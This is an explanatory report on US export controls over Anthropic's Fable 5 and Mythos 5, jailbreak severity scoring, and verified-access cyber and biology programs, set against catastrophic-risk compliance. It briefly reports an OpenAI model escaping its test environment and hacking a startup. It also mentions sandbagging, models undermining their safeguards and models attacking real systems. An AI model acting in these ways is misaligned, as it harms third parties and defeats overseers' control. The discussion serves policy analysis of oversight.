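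The second is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for particular transactions because of an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela among those countries.

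The order's scope is the easiest thing to criticize, because it turned a rule about military intelligence in a few hostile countries into a ban on every foreign person, including Canadian programmers and British government testers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but considers a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government's best reply is probably that Anthropic couldn't tell a Canadian programmer from a Chinese intelligence officer who claimed to be one. The distillation campaigns support this, since thousands of false accounts had got past the company's checks. But the order didn't restrict Americans, and an intelligence officer could just as easily claim to be American.

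Whether using a hosted model is an export at all is a deeper problem. BIS's own advisory opinions had treated access to cloud computing and hosted software as a service, and Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act to change that. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control:

- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect some foreign employees and no ordinary users.
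- Particular answers might count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks.
- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into the rules, and this is what the letter restricted. The government would have to argue that a total ban was necessary because the filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

Rozenshtein still found the legal authority plausible. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, is more skeptical. Anthropic must "release" technology to foreigners inside the United States for their access to be a deemed export. BIS explained in 2016 that a theoretical chance of access to technology is not a release, and a Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

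Commerce could reply that a user can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, as Anthropic has often warned. The essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, even though a determined programmer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If handing over object code isn't a release despite that possibility, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make answering a question a release. The essay also argues that the theory about dangerous answers doesn't match the letter, which named the two models but no particular outputs.

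A further objection is that the EAR generally don't cover published software, and Fable 5 had been open to the public for three days. This is hard to combine with the argument that letting people use a hosted model releases nothing, because on that view Anthropic hadn't published Fable by giving the public access. If access does release the model, the claim that Fable was already published becomes stronger, but so does the government's claim that access is an export. A lawyer could argue the two points as alternatives. The publication argument doesn't help with Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

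Sanctions law wouldn't have been an easy substitute. OFAC's Russia program already covers some cloud services, but IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech in some cases. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

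No court has decided any of this. Legion LegalTech, the company with the Canadian developers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it couldn't win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

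Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion dropped it once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that had represented Legion. A letter that the government withdraws after 18 days is hard to challenge because the customer's problem is likely to disappear before a judge can rule. The developer has more at stake but may prefer to negotiate with the officials who can restore access to its product.

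### What Anthropic promised

When the controls came off, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government:

- Before releasing a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them.
- When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, tell the government and share the new safeguards for testing. It will also send officials its threat reports before it publishes them.
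- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

These promises fill some of the gaps that caused trouble in June. If there had been an agreed way to report jailbreaks, Amazon's finding might have reached government testers first, and they could have compared it with results from other models before anyone threatened an export control. But the commitments are voluntary, and their use of terms such as "significant" and "materially advance" lets Anthropic decide when most of them apply. Officials with early access to a model could also still disagree with its release.

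Anthropic also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. The scale uses four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives attackers much more than their existing tools do |
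| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The total determines a finding's level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it.

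Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have scored high, but the same answer would score zero today because every security scanner can find it.

According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, other models could do everything Fable did. If so, the capability gain was zero and the episode would rate CJS-0, however easy the technique was to use. Officials who believed the same prompts could unlock more of the model would have scored it much higher. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have seen what they disagreed about and tested it by running the prompts on harder code.

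Measuring how much a jailbreak gives attackers beyond existing tools is reasonable for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawing it does little good if ten others offer the same help. BIS's old control on model weights had a similar exemption for models weaker than the best open one. But the baseline keeps rising, so if every developer releases slightly more capable models, each jailbreak may score low even as attackers gain a great deal overall.

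CNAS proposed four criteria a few days before Anthropic's announcement. Three overlap with Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works only for one answer or also for a long task the model carries out by itself. CNAS wanted CAISI and the NSA to receive reports, reproduce the attacks and try them on other companies' models. This seems better than leaving the scoring to developers, who have a commercial interest in low scores.

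Anthropic followed through quickly on some points. It published an early draft of the scale after Fable returned and opened a program for outsiders to report jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls the program unusually transparent. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may tell other affected companies. But the program pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, not those involving biological or chemical weapons.

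The status of the other promises is less clear. The severity scale may still be a draft, and the public can't easily check how much early access or computing power the government has received.

### Whether a general rule has followed

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and directed the NSA director to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days, until August 1, to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

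Section 3(c) of the executive order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing of new AI models. Critics in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the June 12 letter amounted to licensing. The letter probably didn't violate the executive order, though, because Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers.

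No general rule appears to have followed the order, and BIS's November 2026 rule set no test for which models need permission before release. BIS could publish a general rule by giving the models a temporary classification called 0Y521, which Mayer Brown describes as a holding category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know which technical thresholds worried the government.

The government has also obtained restrictions by asking for them. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI said it would first release GPT-5.6 only to selected partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that it did so at the administration's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step and wanted a repeatable process. An official had already told Axios that any model at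 or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. Compliance officers would be unwise to ignore that requirement, even though it isn't in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Congress could replace these letters and requests with a defined power. Shortly before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. A different kind of danger prompted the bill. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked a startup. An export control would have been a poor response, since the model did the damage before any customer,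 foreign or American, had access to it.

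## Verified access to models with dangerous capabilities

Verified access means giving a more capable or less restricted model only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic had been choosing its own partners since April 2026, because a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. No export or sanctions rule required it to ask why those partners wanted Mythos 5 or how well they would guard it. OpenAI also uses verified access for cybersecurity, and both companies now use it for biology.

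The text of a request often doesn't show whether the user is an attacker or a defender. To find out whether a flaw is serious, a defender may have to write code that exploits it, and an attacker needs the same code. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's public models block most cybersecurity work, legitimate or not. A developer that knows who is asking can block less of this work.

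### Anthropic's partners and applicants

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software could use Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

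At first Anthropic mostly picked the members of Project Glasswing. Organizations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 more organizations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Many were in power, water, healthcare or communications, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

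Since October 6, organizations have been able to apply for one of three tiers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier, Specialized Access.

| Tier | Who may apply | Permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
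| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on systems, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires an organization to give its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. All applicants must describe the security work they do.

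Red Team applicants must also support their applications with evidence. A penetration testing firm, which attacks its clients' systems with their permission to find weaknesses, can qualify if it has a recognized accreditation or was recently credited with finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and show a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

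Anthropic requires less proof of security. Applicants for Defense Access attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they will have to use phishing-resistant sign-in methods and will not be allowed to use long-lived keys. The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network connections. Anthropic's software enforces some of these requirements, such as key expiration, but Anthropic apparently relies on customers' own statements about background checks.

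Approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards. The biology classifiers stay on, and no tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. By default, Anthropic retains participants' data so its staff can review requests that automated systems flag. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every Specialized Access application. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

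### OpenAI's Daybreak program

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

Blue removes the filters around some of OpenAI's general models, though the models themselves still refuse many requests. Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on an internal set of requests about advanced attacks, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws together:

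| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference on these requests, because it is meant for more ordinary defensive work, such as analyzing malware or checking a patch. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber accepted a request for a tool that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies. A penetration tester might need that tool, but a thief could use it to take over someone's accounts. Approving the wrong applicant for Red is therefore much worse than approving the wrong one for Blue.

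Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, and go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, a small device for signing in. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. Red is for organizations, which OpenAI assesses on their identity, their intended use, the risk, and whether they can strengthen security more broadly. Organizations need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialized model.

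Under OpenAI's terms, organizations warrant that their application is true and must report any change. They must also report suspected unauthorized use immediately and may not share or resell access without written consent. OpenAI monitors use and can suspend organizations at its sole discretion, without a refund. Approval for Daybreak doesn't exempt anyone from data retention. Even the version for governments forbids offensive operations.

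By September 2026, thousands of people at 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The organizations included some in defense and law enforcement.

Verification has gone wrong at least once. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts, apologized, and emailed their owners instructions for reapplying. In its notice, OpenAI didn't say how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to people it should have refused.

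Neither company's program pages mention an approved user who misused the access. This is weak evidence of safety, because a company is unlikely to announce misuse on a help page and might not notice a careful attacker.

### Access for biologists

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, on April 16, 2026. The first customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The concern is that a model trained on biological data could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. More than 100 scientists had already called for tighter controls on the most sensitive biological data.

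At launch, only organizations in the United States could apply for access to GPT‑Rosalind. According to The Decoder, they had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls to prevent misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure, managed environments. OpenAI's staff review the applications. Eligible organizations anywhere in the world have been able to get access since September 11, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

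Ordinary safeguards may hinder even scientists who don't need a specialized model. OpenAI therefore has a separate route for using its general models in biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted version of its services for select institutions. Before granting access, the company considers their biosafety and security controls. These controls matter because a well-intentioned customer with a careless lab could still cause an accident.

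Anthropic has moved more slowly. Its Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. It has worked with the US government on a program that lets life scientists use Mythos models instead, and has enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists vetted life scientists and cyberdefenders as the people who can use that model.

### How this differs from sanctions screening

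Sanctions screening and verified-access review use much of the same information about who the customer is, where it is, and who owns it, but their defaults are opposite. A developer serves an ordinary customer unless screening finds a reason not to, but it keeps its safeguards in place until an applicant for verified access gives it a reason to relax them. Missing information counts against an applicant for Red Team Access, whereas it usually helps a customer pass a sanctions check, because an unknown owner can't be matched to a name on the list.

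This also changes the workload. In the earlier example, screening a million customers produced about 5,000 false alerts, each taking 20 minutes to clear. A verified-access team reviews only those who apply, but reading a test report and confirming two testers' certificates takes longer than comparing two names. If a Red Team application takes three hours, 1,000 applications take 3,000 hours, nearly twice as long as clearing the alerts. That workload would help explain why Anthropic has missed its two-week target.

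Judging an applicant's purpose is closer to export licensing than to sanctions work, although Anthropic asks Red Team applicants for evidence before any red flag appears. Anthropic also considers how well a customer guards the access, which has a precedent in export law. BIS's repealed control on model weights had an exception that depended on the security of the facility where a company stored the weights.

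A biologist in Ohio with a clean record and plans to kill people would pass a sanctions check. Verified access at least gives someone a reason to ask what the biologist wants the model for. The biologist could lie, and although a lie is harder to maintain when it needs an institution, a project and colleagues to support it, a scientist working at a real institute already has them.

A developer can't substitute sanctions screening for vetting a customer's credentials, or the reverse. A skilled penetration testing firm may belong to a blocked person, and serving it would then be a violation regardless of its certificates. OpenAI's terms overlap with sanctions law here, since they define assistance to sanctioned entities as a form of cyber abuse. A developer is strictly liable for serving a blocked person, but sanctions law doesn't penalize it for giving Red Team Access to an unlisted criminal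 with a convincing résumé.

### Whether defenders get a useful lead

The case for these programs is that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have models of similar strength. There is good evidence that defenders can find them. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws that an attacker could have combined, both in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

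Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organizations said they expected attackers with AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them in the near term. Until a defender fixes a flaw, anyone else who finds it can exploit it. A head start in finding flaws therefore helps most at large software companies that can write a patch and send it to millions of machines, and less at a water utility with old equipment and one technician.

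Some defensive work needs no special access. CyberScoop also reports that a product built on the publicly available Opus 4.8 helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The case for verified access depends on what it adds to this, which is mainly the harder work of proving that a flaw is exploitable. That seems valuable, because a team with 500 reported flaws needs to know which ones to fix first.

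### Small and foreign users

Strict checks exclude people who have done nothing wrong. An independent researcher who writes exploits for a living can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. A consultancy with only one certified tester doesn't meet Anthropic's standard for small firms unless it has one of the recognized credentials. Being left out has practical consequences. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained of frequent refusals across the leading models.

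Both companies have responded partly with subsidies, which reduce the cost of the tools but don't help anyone who can't meet the criteria for access. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, with priority for organizations such as water systems, local governments and community banks. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

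A better response is to let approved firms work on behalf of others. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which a firm's own staff use Claude and the customer receives only finished, reviewed work. A small hospital can then benefit without its own security team. Each service needs separate approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet allow products that let customers prompt the less restricted model directly.

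Foreign users have a harder problem, because their access can depend on the US government as well as the company. Glasswing's expansion in June covered organizations in more than fifteen countries. But when officials let Mythos 5 return later that month, American organizations on the government's list got it first, and DIGIT reported that Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. A foreign bank that builds its defenses around one of these models should plan for the possibility of suddenly losing access.

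### Privacy, insiders and stolen credentials

Applicants give up a good deal of privacy. A security firm probably worries more about data retention than about the selfie, because its prompts may describe unpatched flaws in a client's network. Anyone who broke into the developer's stored data could exploit those flaws. Anthropic exempts some organizations from retention and is preparing a system that will let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control. If it gave up review altogether, it would lose its main way of noticing that an approved user has started attacking strangers.

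Identity checks do little against insiders, who are who they claim to be. Suppose 2,000 organizations each have 20 approved users, and one user in 10,000 is willing to misuse the model. That makes four people, all of whom would pass an identity check. Background checks, small teams and prior approval for each test reduce the risk, and logs help investigators afterwards. Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users make sense because they limit team size. Its Team plans are a weak spot because Defense Access applies to every user on the plan, including those who do no security work.

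An attacker with stolen credentials could skip the application. The false accounts in the distillation campaigns showed how readily people trade access to Claude, and an account with fewer safeguards is worth more. A physical key defeats most phishing because a fake website can't copy it. Replacing API keys every seven days limits the damage from a stolen one. A key stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average, though an attacker with a capable model could still do a lot in that time. OpenAI goes further with GPT-6 Cyber by accepting API requests only from approved internet addresses.

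### Company discretion

A company that decides who gets the best defensive tools has considerable power over the security industry. One firm might have Red Team Access while a competitor with similar skills does not. If an individual fails OpenAI's verification, the company's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. A person on the SDN List can at least petition OFAC for removal and challenge a refusal in court.

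The companies can reply that the alternative is access for no one or for everyone, rather than a neutral process. They also have more reason than a regulator to approve quickly, since approved customers pay. Anthropic's published criteria improve on lobbying because a firm can now see which ones it doesn't meet. They would be more convincing if Anthropic also published figures for approvals, refusals and reversals, and let applicants appeal to someone outside the team that made the decision. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind. The US government's part in Specialized Access brings in an outside view, though not one that a foreign applicant would consider independent.

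### What happens when general release is on hold

Verified access lets a developer put a model to use before its public safeguards are ready. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release generally, while it prepared to test new safeguards on a less powerful Opus model. OpenAI was more cautious with Astra in August 2026, delaying the model after tests showed critical hacking abilities. A few days later, it gave defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had rated below critical.

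On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive described several delays at once. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to steer safely, though not to stop. Press reports partly ran the delays together, but they affect different people:

- Anthropic postponed pretraining, the main training run, of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that this doesn't change the availability of current models.
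- It had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.
- It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Only the pause on general release bears on verified access. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. A public model depends heavily on its classifiers because the developer knows little about most users. For approved users, Anthropic relaxes some classifiers and relies more on vetting and review. It could therefore give them a new model while the public waits, and in October it promised that every tier would include new models. The passage on the pause doesn't mention approved users,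 so it is unclear whether they will get this model before the public does.

The other delays address problems that vetting customers can't solve. The extra weeks before pretraining are for protecting the weights from theft and improving the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

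Alignment matters even with an honest, verified user, because a model told to attack a test system might attack a real one. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry this kind of risk as well as the risk of misuse. It encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode in which a separate check can block the model's risky actions. Anthropic's limit on internal use probably had a similar purpose, since the company knows its employees better than it knows any customer.

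## What compliance can and cannot contribute to catastrophic-risk management

A developer can check every customer carefully and still release a model that is too dangerous, or internally use one that causes harm nobody asked for. Catastrophic-risk management is a developer's work to identify, assess and reduce the chance that its models cause mass harm. The leading developers describe it in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and release decisions.

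Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, effective July 8, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it complies with laws in California and the EU. All three companies test what their models can do and choose safeguards based on the results. Their main decisions are therefore about models, while a compliance officer's are mostly about customers and transactions.

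### The elements compared

Much of the machinery is nonetheless similar.

| Element of a compliance program | Closest counterpart in the frameworks | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Customer knowledge | Identity checks and trusted access | Directly for misuse, but not for a model acting on its own |
| Authority to stop a transaction | Approval before release | Needs changing, because specialists often only advise |
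| Escalation | Reports to safety officers, executives and the board | Directly |
| Records | Reports on capabilities, safeguards and overall risk | Directly, with more reasoning to write down |
| Audit | Reviews of procedure and of risk assessments | Directly for procedure only |
| Disclosure of violations | Incident reports | Needs changing, because an incident may break no rule |
| Training | Very little | No clear counterpart |

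Compliance and catastrophic-risk management overlap most obviously in the need to know who customers are. OpenAI lists know-your-customer (KYC) checks and identity verification among its possible safeguards against malicious users, and Google DeepMind lists user verification. OpenAI also suggests testing such checks by having testers try to open accounts without being caught and measuring how many they can open with given resources. Sanctions teams could use the same test, and the distillation campaigns suggest that some would do badly on it.

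The authority to stop an activity is harder to transfer from compliance to catastrophic-risk management. When a sanctions officer refuses a blocked customer, the chief executive can't lawfully overrule the refusal. A safety specialist doesn't have that legal backing. At OpenAI, leadership appoints the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to deploy a model. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation, though the board can reverse it.

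At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together approve each risk assessment and the plans that depend on it. The officer also reviews major contracts, much as a compliance officer would. Google DeepMind makes release depend on "the appropriate governance function" but doesn't specify what that is. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and says the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

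A compliance hotline could handle reports of suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with almost no redesign, as long as someone receiving them understood the policy. Anthropic's staff can raise these concerns anonymously, either with the Responsible Scaling Officer or with at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company investigates, documents its findings, and updates the board every quarter.

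Compliance record-keeping is also useful for managing catastrophic risk, but the records need different content. Sanctions analysts mostly have to record what they compared and why the match was false, whereas risk assessors have to explain a judgment that may stop being valid. OpenAI, for example, documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Export compliance can also limit what developers disclose about risk. Anthropic lists export control rules among its reasons for redacting public risk reports.

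Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. In the first, which happens about once a year, a reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but does not assess "substantive outcomes". An experienced export auditor could probably do this. In the second, experts on dangerous capabilities examine the reasoning in a risk report and say whether they disagree. Anthropic commits to a full review of the second kind when a model is capable enough to automate AI research and the public report has significant redactions. It also promises a public or private review of all or part of a report whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The Trust is separate from the board and also approves the choice of reviewers.

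Disclosure works differently under voluntary safety policies than under sanctions law. OFAC can reduce a penalty when a company reports its own violation, but a company that breaks a purely voluntary policy has no penalty to reduce. Anthropic promises to tell its board promptly about a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk, but says only that it "may" tell the public. Because a safety incident can also happen when everyone followed the rules, OpenAI's incident plan starts from the event rather than from a violation. As in compliance, staff then assess its severity, contain it, look for the root cause, and work out whether any law requires a report.

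Staff training gets little attention. It isn't among Anthropic's eight governance commitments, and OpenAI's governance framework mentions it in connection with insider threats. A compliance department could help fill this gap. An engineer who changes a model's safeguards should know when the change requires a new review, just as a salesperson should know when to call the export team.

### The case for building on compliance

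The best argument that compliance can contribute to catastrophic-risk management is that export rules have legal force. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this approach with one that separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the ground that a pause by one careful company could leave the least careful ones in the lead. That reasoning may be right, but a developer must obey BIS export rules whether or not its competitors do.

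The law already requires some catastrophic-risk management. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic endorsed the law and published a separate compliance framework to meet it. A developer that fails to follow its own published framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

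The law is weaker than these duties might suggest. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harms by regulating the largest models. Under SB 53, the developer writes most of its own framework. A million-dollar penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue, and companies have a reason to commit to less when they can be penalized for breaking their commitments.

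Compliance staff also have useful skills that safety researchers are rarely hired for. They know how to run a hold, track down a missing document, write a procedure that a tired engineer can follow, and answer an investigator's questions years later. OpenAI already uses legal and compliance reviews to check that its risk management functions follow its governance framework, and its legal department oversees updates.

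A third argument concerns the habit of stopping until a doubt is resolved. Under the EAR, an exporter with an unresolved red flag doesn't ship. OpenAI sometimes applies similar logic to models, and says it has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did so when it delayed Astra in August 2026, because it still couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities after a few days of tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

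The habit might not carry over from customers to models, though, because holding a flagship model can make a developer lose its lead, whereas holding one $50,000 order annoys one customer. Anthropic's shutdown in June showed that a company can switch off its best model within hours when the government orders it to, but it is weaker evidence that a company would do so because of its own doubts.

Finally, compliance produces logs and dated decisions. Without them, an outside reviewer has to rely on what the company's staff remember and choose to disclose. A risk team would be much easier to check if it kept records the way an export compliance department does.

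### The case against

Compliance staff apply rules that other people wrote, often for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors its position on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the filing also warns that new rules could stop the company from serving customers linked to China and add compliance duties. A compliance department would have to put such rules first, whether or not they improved safety, and at times they could take up all its time.

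Export controls also serve foreign policy. BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule alongside a trade truce with China, but the suspension did not make listed companies' subsidiaries any safer. A team that judged danger by the export rules would still have had to revise its assessment.

Compliance lists are also limited because somebody has to recognize a hazard before it can be listed. OpenAI has "research categories" for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but that it can't yet measure well enough, or that mainly weaken other safeguards. These include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and a model's ability to undermine the safeguards placed on it. No regulator's list covers these in a form that a screening analyst could use, and the people most likely to notice a new hazard are researchers who have time to look for ones nobody has asked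 about.

Anthropic and OpenAI separate legal compliance from catastrophic-risk management in their written policies. Anthropic says it wants its policy to concentrate on the measures that matter most for catastrophic risk, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's legal framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A team working only from the legal definition could spend its effort on the smaller disasters, which are easier to imagine and document.

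Legal review may also make risk assessments less candid. A good assessment describes plainly where the safeguards might fail, and a lawyer may worry about how that would read in court. BIS penalizes companies for deliberately avoiding knowledge, but it can't make anyone write candidly. A risk report that lawyers have edited mainly to reduce liability would be less useful to the people deciding whether to release the model.

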